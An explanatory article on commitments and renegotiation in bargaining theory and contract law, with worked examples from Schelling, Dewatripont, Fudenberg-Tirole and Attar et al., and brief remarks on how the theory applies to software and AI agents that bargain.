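# Whether artificial agents can make commitments that cannot be renegotiated

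## Commitments, threats and what it means to reopen a deal

A commitment is a step an agent takes now that fixes what it will do later, or makes that harder to change. Signing a contract is a commitment, and so is burning the bridge behind one's own army. People and firms commit themselves partly to influence others. A threat or promise is credible when others have good reason to expect the agent to carry it out, and a commitment can supply that reason. But the parties to an agreement can usually change it if they all consent, which economists call renegotiation. If everyone can see in advance that the parties will want to do this, the original terms lose much of their effect.

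The same weakness may affect artificial agents, from simple trading programs to AI systems that bargain on behalf of people or of each other. Some features of software seem to favour firm commitments, since a program can act automatically and other programs can sometimes read its code beforehand. But software is also easy to rewrite, and two programs can reopen a deal in a fraction of a second. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". An AI system could bind itself to erase private information after using it, which no person can reliably do. The same ability could make extortion easier, or prevent anyone from calling off a dangerous course of action.

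### Binding oneself

The modern theory of commitment begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The essay considers bargains in which both sides prefer a deal to no deal, but more for one means less for the other. Each side would give ground rather than lose the deal, and knows the other would too, so the facts alone do not settle the terms. Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

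Schelling's main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Insisting on $16,000 achieves little, since the seller knows that the buyer would go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 if the price paid is more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost $22,000 in total, which is more than it is worth to the buyer. Once the seller has seen proof of the bet, the seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

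A delegate (a person, firm or program that acts for someone else under instructions) can serve the same purpose. If a board of directors has authorised its buyer to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, the buyer cannot offer more, and a seller who knows this gains nothing by holding out.

Both sides can use the tactic, which makes it dangerous. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post in a culture where a certain form of words makes any offer final. Each may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives. If the letters demand incompatible prices, there is no sale, even though both people wanted one. Each side also has a reason to hurry, because committing first is an advantage. Writers on AI call the resulting contest a commitment race.

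### Two ways out of a commitment

An agent reneges when it breaks or rewrites a commitment without the other party's consent. Renegotiation requires everyone's consent, and it is harder to prevent because most protections against reneging depend on someone objecting. Courts wait for an injured party to sue, and a bad reputation usually starts with a complaint. When all the parties have accepted new terms, nobody has a reason to sue or complain.

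Game theorists ran into this distinction when they studied threats in repeated games, where the same players meet repeatedly. They usually considered a threat credible if no single player would want to back out when the time came to carry it out. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, pointed out that a threat can pass this test and still be implausible, because the players may all prefer to back out together. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, call this a problem of "collective opportunism" and distinguish it from the case in which one side can void a contract by itself. In a renegotiation, either side can refuse the new offer and keep the old terms.

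Threats are especially vulnerable to renegotiation. A threat needs a commitment when carrying it out would hurt both sides, as a long strike over a few cents an hour would. The threatening party doesn't want to carry it out, either before or after the other side defies it. Schelling observed that once the threat has failed, it has no deterrent value, and the commitment is the only remaining reason to act on it. Both parties would then gain from undoing the commitment, so their new agreement would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off.

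A commitment may fail if people foresee that it will be reopened. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, give the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that the pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday morning the pupils have studied, and everyone would be happier without the test. Cancelling it is better ex post, after the commitment has had its chance to work. But the possibility of cancelling is harmful ex ante, before the pupils decide whether to study, because pupils who expect a cancellation may not study at all.

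Dewatripont and Maskin argue that if the original contract could cover every relevant contingency, the power to renegotiate could never help the parties and might hurt them. It could not help because any improvement they would later agree on could have gone into the contract at the start. Real contracts leave gaps, so the power to reopen them is also useful when something unexpected happens. But because that power might also hurt them, two parties might still want to give it up in advance.

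A promise never to renegotiate does not prevent renegotiation, since the parties can agree to drop that promise too. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that even parties who have agreed to forfeit a large sum to an outsider if they change the terms can pay the outsider to permit the change, and will do so whenever the original contract requires something wasteful.

Schelling had found the same weakness in the house buyer's bet. The seller can offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer, and warn that the house will otherwise sell for $16,000. At that price the third person collects nothing on the bet, so even a small sum is worth taking. Buyer and seller are then back where they started. The bet therefore binds the buyer only to the extent that the third person is hard to reach or unwilling to deal.

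A promise is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, who may waive it. A threat that its target could waive would be useless, because the target would do so at once. Schelling therefore treated the commitment behind a threat as one made to a third party, real or fictitious.

### Chicken, with and without reopening

The game of Chicken shows how reopening a commitment affects a threat. Two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses to Dare (keep going) or Swerve. The payoffs below come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), a paper on agreements that leave every player at least as well off however they would have played the original game. Higher numbers are better for the driver who receives them. The right-hand column adds the assumption that drivers who have both committed to Dare can always stop before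 the crash and settle for 3 each.

| First driver | Second driver | Payoffs if commitments are final | Payoffs if a clash is always reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Dare | -9, -9 | 3, 3 |
| Dare | Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve | Dare | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

If commitments are final and the first driver visibly commits to Dare, perhaps by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, the second driver can crash for -9 or Swerve for 1. The second driver swerves, and the first earns 5. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash and each earns -9.

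The risk of a clash discourages drivers from choosing Dare. Suppose the drivers choose without seeing each other's choice, and one of them thinks the other will Dare with probability *p*. For that driver, Dare is worth 5 − 14*p* on average and Swerve is worth 3 − 2*p*, so Dare is better only if *p* is below one in six.

Suppose instead that the drivers reopen every clash. Against a driver who dares, a driver earns 3 by daring and 1 by swerving. Against a driver who swerves, a driver earns 5 by daring and 3 by swerving. Dare is better in both cases, so both drivers commit to it, reopen the clash and end with 3 each. Renegotiation prevents the crash, but it also prevents either driver from winning 5 by threatening to dare, because the other driver no longer has any reason to swerve.

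Whether this is an improvement depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the two drivers would have crashed, each gains 12. If one driver would have committed first and won, that driver loses 2 and the other gains 2.

The result also depends on the probability *r* that reopening succeeds. On average, a clash is worth 12*r* − 9 to each driver. The second driver will defy a commitment to Dare only if that exceeds the payoff of 1 from swerving, which requires *r* to be above five in six. At four in five, reopening usually succeeds but the threat still works, and a second driver who defies it by mistake faces a one-in-five chance of disaster.

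The even settlement is an assumption too. Splits of 5 and 1 in either direction are also Pareto improvements on a crash. As Schelling noted, two parties who both want to undo a commitment may disagree about how, since different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes. If the second driver expected only 1 from the settlement, that driver would gain nothing by defying the threat.

The timing of renegotiation also matters. In the model in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025), players can renegotiate at the start of each round but not after they have committed, so incompatible demands destroy whatever the players were bargaining over in that round. This corresponds to the column with final commitments.

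People who can commit do not always take full advantage of it. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of participants divide €12, with one proposing a split and the other accepting or refusing it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit irrevocably to a minimum share. A responder who cared only about money would have demanded €10, but responders asked for only about half. When both sides could commit, they again settled on about half, and by the later rounds the pairs wasted almost none of the money. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. Artificial agents may not share these dispositions, so the experiment is weak evidence about how they would behave.

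### When the penalty is what makes a promise work

In Chicken, the lost threat was a way to take a larger share. Other penalties support cooperation, and losing them can hurt everyone. Farrell and Maskin's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by cheating, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose, for illustration, that in each round both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0.

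Suppose the players promise to cooperate and agree that any cheating will end cooperation for good. A cheat then gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so patient players keep their promise. But the penalty hurts the innocent player as much as the cheat, so after a single lapse, forgiving it and going back to earning 2 each looks like a Pareto improvement. If both players expect forgiveness every time, however, cheating carries no penalty, so both cheat in every round and each earns 1 instead of 2.

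Farrell and Maskin also proved that some penalties survive renegotiation. For this to happen, the innocent player must do at least as well during the punishment as under normal cooperation. With the numbers above, the cheat could be required to cooperate for several rounds while the other player takes 3 each time, before both return to normal. The innocent player then has no reason to end the punishment early. If the players care enough about the future, the cheat will accept the penalty too, because refusing it only starts the punishment again. Some cooperation is therefore possible even with renegotiation, though it can't rely on penalties that everyone would rather waive.

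Lending has the same problem. In a model that Dewatripont and Maskin describe, a bad project needs a dollar in each of two periods and returns, say, $1.50 at the end, so nobody should start it. But once the first dollar is spent, a second dollar brings back $1.50, so a lender with money to spare will provide it. Entrepreneurs with bad projects know this and apply for the first loan. A lender without enough capital for a second loan can deter them better. Another lender could still provide the second loan, but is less likely to because it would know less about the project.

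### Four questions about any commitment

These examples suggest what to ask of any commitment, whether a person, a firm or a program makes it.

- Who could reopen it? The list includes anyone whose consent would release the committed party, such as the third person in the house buyer's bet, and anyone with the power to change a delegate's instructions.
- Would they gain by reopening it? The answer can change with time. The teacher and the pupils wanted the test on Monday and not on Tuesday.
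- Could outsiders see it? Schelling imagined firms that hold other people's commitments for a living and depend on "a reputation for never renegotiating". Such a firm would lose future business by giving way once, but only if future customers found out.
- What stops them? It may be too late to act, as it is for a driver without a steering wheel, or the necessary people may be impossible to find. Boukouras, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, showed that contracting parties can block renegotiation by issuing financial claims against themselves. If they do not know how many claims exist or who holds them, they cannot tell whom they would have to pay off, and they do not try.

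## A firm's contract with its workers: how mutual consent undoes a threat

When a threat depends on a commitment to an outsider, the outsider may agree to waive that commitment, like the third person in Schelling's house-buying example. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, worked out when this happens, using the example of a monopoly that wants to keep a rival out of its market.

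The firm wants to threaten high output, which would push prices down and make entry unprofitable. But once a rival has entered, high output hurts the firm too, so it would rather produce less. In the model, as Dewatripont and Maskin describe it, the firm therefore signs a contract with its workers in advance that promises high severance pay. This makes layoffs expensive, so the firm would keep its workforce, and therefore its output, after a rival entered. A rival who knows about the contract may stay away.

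Suppose, for example, that after the rival enters, the firm and its workers together earn 3 at high output and 5 at low output. The rival loses 1 at high output, gains 2 at low output, and gets nothing if it stays out. Under the contract, the workers receive 1 at either output level, plus severance pay of 3 if output is low.

| After the rival enters | Firm | Workers | Firm and workers together | Rival |
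|---|---|---|---|---|
| High output | 2 | 1 | 3 | -1 |
| Low output, full severance pay | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Low output, severance pay cut to 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Without a contract the firm would choose low output, and the rival would enter. Severance pay only moves money from the firm to the workers, but it makes the firm prefer high output, which leaves it with 2 instead of 1. If nobody could change the contract, the rival would expect to lose 1 and stay out.

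Suppose the rival enters anyway. The firm and its workers are now heading for a total of 3 when they could have 5. If the workers accept severance pay of 1 instead of 3, the firm can cut output and each side gets 1 more than it otherwise would, so both agree to the change. The rival can foresee this, so it enters and earns 2.

Promising more severance pay does not help. The workers would get only 1 if the firm kept output high, so they gain by accepting 2 whether the contract promises them 4 or 400. Dewatripont concluded that when the firm and its workers have the same information, the contract does not deter entry.

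The reasoning applies well beyond labour contracts. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, point out that a contract with a third party changes an opponent's behaviour only by committing someone to a wasteful action in a situation everyone expects to avoid. If that situation arises, the parties to the contract can drop the wasteful action and share what they save. So if nothing hinders renegotiation, the opponent should act as though there were no contract. The parties do need a way to share the savings, and Gerratana and Koçkesen cite work by Bensaid and Gary-Bobo in which contracts keep some force because the parties cannot compensate each other.

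### What the workers do not know

Dewatripont also found that if the firm or the workers have private information, some of the excess output can survive renegotiation, so the threat remains partly effective. The reasoning is easiest to follow in an entry game from Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, where the rival's payoffs are the same as above.

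Suppose the firm's costs may be low or high, and only the firm finds out which. With low costs, the firm and workers together earn 3 at high output and 5 at low output, as before. With high costs, they earn 0 at high output and 4 at low output. Cutting output therefore raises their joint earnings by 2 when costs are low and by 4 when costs are high. The contract still gives the workers 1, plus severance pay of 3 if output is low.

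If the rival enters and nobody changes the contract, a low-cost firm keeps output high, for the same reason as before. A high-cost firm cuts output and pays the severance, because it would then break even, whereas at high output it would lose 1 after paying the workers. So the workers get 1 from a low-cost firm and 4 from a high-cost firm.

Suppose a low-cost firm proposes the same deal as before, in which it cuts output and the workers get 2. Both sides would gain. But a high-cost firm would like this deal even more, because it would keep 2 instead of breaking even. Its workers would then get 2 instead of 4. The workers cannot tell which kind of firm is asking, so they refuse if they suspect that costs are high.

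The low-cost firm cannot remove the suspicion by offering more. The workers need 4 to be sure they won't lose, and a low-cost firm that paid them 4 would keep only 1. It does better by leaving the contract unchanged and keeping 2.

It doesn't help if the workers make the proposal, as the union does in Dewatripont's model. They might offer to reduce severance pay only for a firm with low costs, but then a firm with high costs would claim to have low ones to get the reduction.

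The rival therefore faces high output from a low-cost firm and low output from a high-cost firm. If the probability of low costs is *q*, entering is worth 2 − 3*q* on average, so the rival stays out if *q* is above 2/3 and enters despite the contract if *q* is lower.

A contract that tried to keep output high in every case would fail. Suppose severance pay were 5, so that even a high-cost firm would rather keep output high. The workers would then get 1 whatever the firm's costs were. If the firm offered them 2 for permission to cut output, they would gain 1 in either case, so they would agree without needing to know its costs. The threat remains credible only if the contract lets a high-cost firm cut output by paying severance, because the workers refuse other changes for fear of losing that payment.

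Gerratana and Koçkesen sum this up as "Credibility requires tolerance for the worst case scenarios". They apply it to limits on inflation or budget deficits. A government most wants to break these limits when unemployment is high, so a limit that made no allowance for it would not survive renegotiation.

The exception depends heavily on how suspicious the workers are. Suppose there is a three in four chance that costs are low. Under the contract with severance pay of 3, the workers would receive an average of 1.75, so they would gain on average by accepting 2 from any firm that asked to renegotiate. They refuse only if they take the request as a sign of high costs. Gerratana and Koçkesen count a contract as safe from renegotiation if such a suspicion could justify refusing every offer.

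Less suspicious workers would need a stronger reason to refuse. A low-cost firm would pay them at most 3 in total for permission to cut output, so the contract would have to give them at least 3 on average. That requires severance pay of 8, and a high-cost firm will pay 8 only if cutting output is worth at least that much to it. So private information protects a threat best when the firm's possible circumstances differ widely.

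The protection can also wear off as the parties learn about each other. Dewatripont and Maskin describe an insurer that supports a firm in bad times, provided the firm employs fewer people than is efficient. The inefficiency stops profitable firms from claiming the support. But once a firm has cut employment in the first year, the insurer knows that times are bad, and the two can agree to restore employment in the second. A profitable firm that foresees this has more reason to make a false claim.

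One remedy is for some profitable firms to behave like struggling ones in the first year, so that the insurer learns less. Another is to stop the insurer from observing the first year's employment. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that parties to a contract may go without monitoring or accounting systems for this reason.

### When outsiders cannot see the contract

The rival in these examples can read the original contract. In many markets it could not, and a threat cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a hidden contract with a delegate can still work as a commitment. He compared the Nash equilibria (outcomes in which no player would gain by changing only its own plan) with and without the contract. He found that they are the same if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of motivating the delegate, and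 that the delegate and its employer value income and effort in the same way.

Katz thought these conditions would usually fail. When they fail, terms that an employer adopts only to motivate a delegate or to share risk can also commit the delegate in its dealings with others. For instance, if a salesperson works hard only when paid by volume, competitors can guess that the contract rewards volume and that the salesperson will price aggressively.

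Katz's result is also less informative about games in which players move in turn, because these often have Nash equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. In an example from *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002), a proposer divides $6 with a responder by making either a low offer of $1 or a high offer of $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder acting alone would accept the low offer, but the responder can hire a delegate whose pay depends on refusing low offers and accepting high ones.

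If the proposer can see the delegate's contract, it makes the high offer. If it can see only that the responder has hired a delegate, it has to guess the terms. A low offer earns $5 if the delegate accepts it, and a high offer earns $1 for certain, so the proposer makes the high offer if it thinks the delegate is at least 80% likely to refuse a low one. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the proposer should think so, since nobody would pay for a delegate who accepts the same offers as the employer would. They assume, however, that the responder and the delegate cannot renegotiate after the offer arrives. If they could, and both knew that the offer was low, they would agree to accept it and share the dollar.

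A third party's ignorance can also prevent this renegotiation. Gerratana and Koçkesen's 2009 paper, revised and published as *Strategic Effects of Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (2012), considers a third party who cannot see what the opponent did. Suppose the responder gets $1 from a low offer and $3 from a high one, and has agreed to pay the third party $1 if it accepts an offer and nothing if it refuses. Accepting a low offer then leaves the responder with nothing, so it may as well refuse.

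If the offer is low, the responder would like to accept it and pay the third party 50 cents instead of the full dollar. Both would gain. But the third party sees only the request, not the offer. If it thinks the offer was high, it expects the full dollar anyway and turns the request down. The proposer knows this, so it makes the high offer.

This protection has the same limit as the workers' suspicion. Gerratana and Koçkesen show that it fails in a game where the commitment requires the responder to take the same action whatever the opponent does. The third party would then expect the same payment in every case and could safely accept any higher offer.

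In *Commitment without reputation* (2015), Gerratana and Koçkesen compare visible and hidden contracts in more general games where one party has private information. If the opponent can see the contract, the player who moves second gets the best result that any renegotiation-proof strategy allows. If the opponent can't see it, such strategies can still support that result, but other results are also possible. The table applies these findings to the entry game with uncertain costs.

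| Original contract | Chance of low costs above two in three | Chance of low costs below two in three |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, cannot change | Rival stays out | Rival stays out |
| Hidden, cannot change | Rival may enter or stay out | Rival may enter or stay out |
| Visible, open to renegotiation | Rival stays out | Rival enters |
| Hidden, open to renegotiation | Rival may enter or stay out | Rival enters |

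A hidden contract can deter a rival from entering only if the rival believes the contract exists. If the rival expects no such contract, it enters even when one exists, because it cannot see the contract.

### Public contracts and secret changes

A contract may also be public at first and change in secret later, as a debt contract can. Shareholders of an indebted firm keep the profits if things go well, while creditors bear part of the loss if things go badly. Shareholders therefore have a reason to produce more than would be best for the firm as a whole, and a competitor who expects this produces less. Fulghieri and Nagarajan (1992), in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, asked what happens if firms can secretly buy back their debt.

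When everyone has the same information, each firm buys back all of its debt just before choosing its output. It waits until then because the competitor would notice an earlier buyback and raise its own output. But the competitor can predict the late buyback, so the debt has no effect. If borrowing costs anything, neither firm borrows.

Private information again preserves part of the commitment. Suppose a firm learns whether its prospects are good or poor, but its creditors do not. Debt is worth more when prospects are good, so creditors who can't tell will ask too much when a firm with poor prospects tries to buy back its debt. That firm can show that its prospects are poor by leaving some of the debt in place, and so pay a lower price for the rest. The remaining debt still pushes it towards high output. The competitor cannot see how much debt is left, but it knows there may be some, so it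 produces less. The firm benefits from the competitor's lower output even when its own prospects are good and it has bought back all its debt.

Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, studied two employers who announce contracts with their delegates and can then renegotiate them in secret. They found that an announcement can still influence the other side, depending on how each delegate's best action changes with the other's and on whether the other side's actions help or harm the employer. In their model, the effect requires that renegotiation be possible. An announced contract can matter even after the parties have replaced it, because the delegate can refuse a replacement that gives them less.

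### When the delegate is software

None of these economists wrote about software, but their theorems suggest that a program could commit a company less firmly than a workforce could. Suppose a company tells a pricing program to undercut any new competitor, even at a loss. A competitor enters, and the program reports that costs are low and that a price war would waste money. If the company can read the program's data and calculations, it can check the report, so it has none of the doubts that made the workers refuse and can agree to call off the price war. A competitor who expects this has little reason to fear the original instruction.

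Making the program harder to read might not restore the threat. The workers' ignorance mattered because their interests conflicted with the firm's, since every dollar the firm saved on severance was a dollar they lost. A program with no interests of its own has no reason to misreport, so the firm could get the information by asking it. The threat would regain its protection only if the program, or someone who profits from it, stood to gain by misleading the firm.

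A company could also choose not to record the information its program has, much as Dewatripont and Maskin's contracting parties might choose not to monitor each other. But the company would then find it harder to notice the program's mistakes.

A competitor who can inspect the program's current instructions can see whether the threat is in place, so the company can't secretly withdraw it. But inspection doesn't stop the company from changing the instructions after the competitor has entered, and the competitor would welcome that change.

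A result about reneging gives another reason to let outsiders see what backs a commitment. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, models borrowers who can default but lose whatever assets they own if they do. Borrowers with more assets have more to lose, so they can credibly promise a higher interest rate and attract a larger loan. In Li's example, a borrower known to own 0.24 can borrow 0.2 at 20% interest, and a borrower known to own at least 0.75 can borrow 0.5 at 50%. If lenders cannot see the assets and some borrowers may own only 0.24, every borrower gets the smaller loan, however rare the poorest borrowers are.

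By the same reasoning, a program may gain nothing from having commitments that are very hard to break if outsiders cannot distinguish it from a program whose owner can rewrite it at will. Li's result covers a single deal and depends on a particular assumption about how lenders interpret unexpected offers. Models of long-running relationships have led to the opposite conclusion, that private information of this kind does affect the terms.

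Under these theorems, a delegate therefore works better if outsiders can see its instructions and its owner cannot see its information. Software could in principle meet both conditions, because publishing a program's code does not reveal the data it will use. But the workers in Dewatripont's model could also refuse to change the contract, and a program cannot block a change if its owner can replace it unilaterally.

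## Clauses that forbid changes, and a contract designed to make changes unprofitable

A firm that wants its contract with its workers to deter a rival could add a clause forbidding changes, but the firm and its workers could later agree to drop that clause too. English and American law mostly lets them do this, although some courts enforce a weaker clause that requires changes to be in writing.

### What the courts have decided

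The best-known statement of the rule comes from the New York case *Beatty v. Guggenheim* (1919). A mining company sent an employee to the Yukon to investigate some claims, and while there he bought a share in others nearby. His contract barred him from taking an interest in any similar business and required any waiver or change of its terms to be in a signed document. The company's president and general manager consented to the purchase, but not in writing. The company later bought the claims itself and argued that the oral consent did not count, so the employee could not keep his profit.

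The court disagreed, and the employee received $27,300 and 5,460 shares. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "the clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." He added that no limit two people place on themselves can destroy their power to make a new contract. That statement went further than the case required, since the clause ruled out only unwritten changes.

Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, found no English or American case in which someone had asked a court to enforce a complete ban on changes to a two-party contract. But the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, states, as Cardozo did, that parties cannot give up the power to change their duties by a later agreement.

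A century after Cardozo's opinion, the UK Supreme Court took a different view of unwritten changes under English law in *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018). Rock rented offices in London and owed its landlord more than £12,000. Rock's director proposed a new payment schedule, and the trial judge found that the landlord's credit controller had agreed to it by telephone. Her boss then rejected the schedule, and the landlord locked Rock out. The contract required both sides to sign any variation before it took effect, so the court held that the telephone agreement did not change the contract.

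Lord Sumption, who wrote the main judgment, pointed out that nearly all contracts restrict what the parties may do later, and saw no reason why they should not also restrict the form of later changes. He thought businesses had good reasons to require changes to be in writing, because this reduces disputes about what the parties agreed and helps a company control which of its staff can agree to changes.

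The two decisions conflict over spoken changes but not over signed ones. Lord Briggs, who agreed with the result in *Rock* for narrower reasons, wrote that nobody doubts that the parties can remove such a clause in writing. The clause therefore protects against casual, disputed or unauthorised changes, but it does not stop two parties who both want new terms and are willing to sign them. Signing a document slows people down a little but would hardly slow down two programs that can sign electronically.

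New York's legislature later passed a statute that gave such clauses some force. An opinion in *Green v. Doniger* warned that the statute would be useless if a party could avoid it by calling an unwritten change an "abandonment" of the contract.

### Should the law allow unchangeable contracts?

In *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, Jolls (1997) argued that people may be better off if they can commit to a contract even when both will later want to change it. She proposed that the law let at least sophisticated parties make such commitments.

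Davis explains why parties might want to forbid changes to their contract, with the example of a software developer who agrees in March to build a website for a retailer's product launch in October. In August, when the retailer has no time to find anyone else, the developer could threaten to stop work unless the price goes up. If the price could not change, the developer would gain nothing by bluffing and would have no reason to win the job with a low price it never meant to honour. But sometimes the developer really will stop work at the old price, and then both sides would be better off if they could raise it.

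An unchangeable contract could also encourage the developer to invest in qualities that both parties can see but neither can prove in court, such as the look and feel of the site. If the contract lets the developer make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the developer can charge the full value of a good site, so it has a reason to build one. But if the retailer can refuse the offer and then haggle, the price may end up too low to repay the investment.

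Davis nevertheless concludes that courts have no compelling reason to enforce bans on changes. A ban with the right exceptions is hard to write. For example, the parties might want to allow changes in an "unusually severe" downturn but be unable to define one. They could also disguise a change as a separate transaction. Asking for a ban can also weaken a party's position, since a customer who asks for one may reveal that it has few other suppliers.

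Flexibility can also help parties reach a deal. *Designing Contract Modification* points out that a party who expects its bargaining power to grow may sign earlier if it can seek better terms later. Otherwise it might wait or not sign at all, and both sides would lose the benefits of a longer relationship.

Some unchangeable contracts would harm outsiders. In one of Davis's examples, customers must pay their supplier a large penalty if they switch to a cheaper rival. The supplier and its customers can gain by reducing the penalty and letting such a rival in, but an unchangeable penalty would keep the rival out. A ban on changes would similarly restore the threat that Dewatripont's firm loses when its workers accept lower severance pay.

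Davis also argues that parties who want an unchangeable contract can already get something close to it. They can agree that if they ever change the terms, the benefits of the change will go to a trust with many beneficiaries. A single outsider would accept a small payment to release them, as in Schelling's example of the house buyer, but making a deal with many people is much more expensive. Davis found no sign that anyone uses a trust this way, although common financial contracts contain the main elements. He thinks the most likely explanation is that very few parties would benefit.

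Davis thinks that companies can often do without a ban on changes because reputation, professional pride and a sense of fairness already discourage bad behaviour. Artificial agents that lack these motives might have more use for a ban.

Major League Baseball provides an example of an outsider who can block contract changes. According to Davis, the players' union had a policy of refusing any change to a player's contract that offered the player no actual or potential benefit. One justification was that club owners might otherwise harass players into accepting pay cuts. The union has its own reasons to refuse, so it is harder to buy off than a stranger who only holds a bet.

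### Pay that both sides will want to change

Davis's developer might also receive a bonus based on how many people visit the website in its first six months. Once the work is finished, the bonus can no longer affect its quality. If the developer dislikes risk more than the retailer does, both would then prefer to replace the bonus with a fixed payment. But a developer who expects this has less reason to do good work. Jolls thought this problem could arise in almost any job where a risk-averse person's effort comes well before its results, including sharecropping and managing a company.

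Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole built the standard model of this problem in 1990. In it, one party's effort affects the result but the other party cannot observe that effort, a situation called moral hazard. Attar and colleagues use the same model, and the numbers below come from their worked example.

An employer earns 1,300 if a project goes well and 100 if it goes badly. The chance of success is three in four if the worker works hard and one in four if not. The worker's satisfaction is the square root of pay, minus 2 if they work hard. Each extra unit of pay therefore adds less satisfaction than the one before, so the worker dislikes risk. The worker could get a satisfaction of 10 elsewhere.

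The cheapest contract that makes hard work worthwhile pays 169 for success and 81 for failure. The square roots of these are 13 and 9.

- Hard work gives the worker ¾ × 13 + ¼ × 9 − 2 = 10.
- Slacking gives ¼ × 13 + ¾ × 9 = 10.

The worker is therefore just willing to work hard, and a slightly wider gap in pay would make hard work the better choice. A hard worker costs the employer 147 on average.

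Suppose the worker has worked hard and nobody knows the result yet. The employer could now offer a fixed wage of 145. This would save the employer 2 on average and raise the worker's satisfaction from 10 to 10.04. But a worker who expected the offer would slack, because earning 145 without the effort would give a satisfaction of 12.04.

Fudenberg and Tirole concluded that an employer who can renegotiate cannot get the worker to work hard every time. In their solution, the worker sometimes slacks, so the employer doesn't know how hard the worker has worked when there is a chance to make a new offer. As in Dewatripont's model, this ignorance protects part of the original contract, but some of the work doesn't get done.

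### How a coin toss discourages the offer

Attar and colleagues keep the employer uncertain in a different way, which lets the worker work hard every time. Their contract includes a private channel and a coin toss.

1. The employer makes an offer to renegotiate.
2. Before answering, the worker can privately report the offer through a channel that the contract provides.
3. A report triggers a fair coin toss, which only the worker sees. A good toss improves the worker's pay under the old contract, and a bad toss reduces it.
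4. The worker accepts the new offer or refuses it. After a refusal, the old contract stays in force with its adjusted pay.

With the numbers above, the old contract would have these terms:

| What the worker reports | Pay for success | Pay for failure | Satisfaction of a hard worker | Average cost to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 169 | 81 | 10 | 147 |
| An offer, followed by a good toss | 225 | 121 | 12 | 199 |
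| An offer, followed by a bad toss | 121 | 49 | 8 | 103 |

Suppose the employer offers the fixed wage of 145, which is worth 10.04 to a hard worker. If the worker reports the offer, they can refuse it after a good toss and get 12, or accept it after a bad toss and get 10.04. Reporting therefore yields about 11 on average, compared with 10.04 for accepting without a report.

The offer raises the employer's expected cost from 147 to 172. After a bad toss, the employer pays 145 to replace a contract that would have cost 103. After a good toss, the worker refuses the offer and the employer has to pay an average of 199.

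Other offers do not help:

| Fixed wage offered | Cost after a bad toss | Cost after a good toss | Average cost to employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 147 |
| 101 | 101 (worker accepts) | 199 (worker refuses) | 150 |
| 145 | 145 (worker accepts) | 199 (worker refuses) | 172 |
| 197 | 197 (worker accepts) | 197 (worker accepts) | 197 |

A hard worker would refuse anything below 100 even after a bad toss, and would have no reason to report it. So the employer does best by making no offer. The coin toss never happens, and the worker works hard because the pay will stay risky. The employer does as well as it would if renegotiation were impossible.

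The worker has to see the toss before answering. If neither side could see it, the worker would judge the old contract by its average value, and the employer could replace it with a fixed wage as before. The contract works because the worker knows more than the employer when deciding. Attar and colleagues prove that, with a small adjustment to settle the worker's choice between equally good options, the employer can always get a result as close as it likes to the one it would get if renegotiation were impossible.

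### Keeping the report secret until the end

If the employer could see the worker's report, it could offer 145 only to a worker who had not reported the offer. The worker would prefer a guaranteed 10.04 to a gamble that averages 10, so would keep quiet and accept. The report therefore has to stay private while the offer is open.

But if the worker refuses, the report and the toss must become public, because the parties need to know which row of the old contract applies and a court may have to check that the employer paid the right amount. If the worker accepts the new terms, the old contract never takes effect and the report can stay secret permanently.

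A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that carries out a deal automatically, can let a worker keep a message secret until choosing to reveal it, even though everyone can read what is on the blockchain. The worker chooses a message, adds a secret random number, and publishes a hash of the two. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from its inputs but practically impossible to work backwards from. The worker can later reveal the message and the number, and anyone can check them by recomputing the hash. Without the random number, the employer could compute the hash of each of the few possible messages and see which one matched.

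The smart contract cannot easily show a coin toss to the worker alone, so Attar and colleagues make the toss public. They give the worker two ways to report an offer. One raises the old contract's pay on heads and lowers it on tails, and the other does the reverse. The employer can see how the coin landed but not which report the worker chose.

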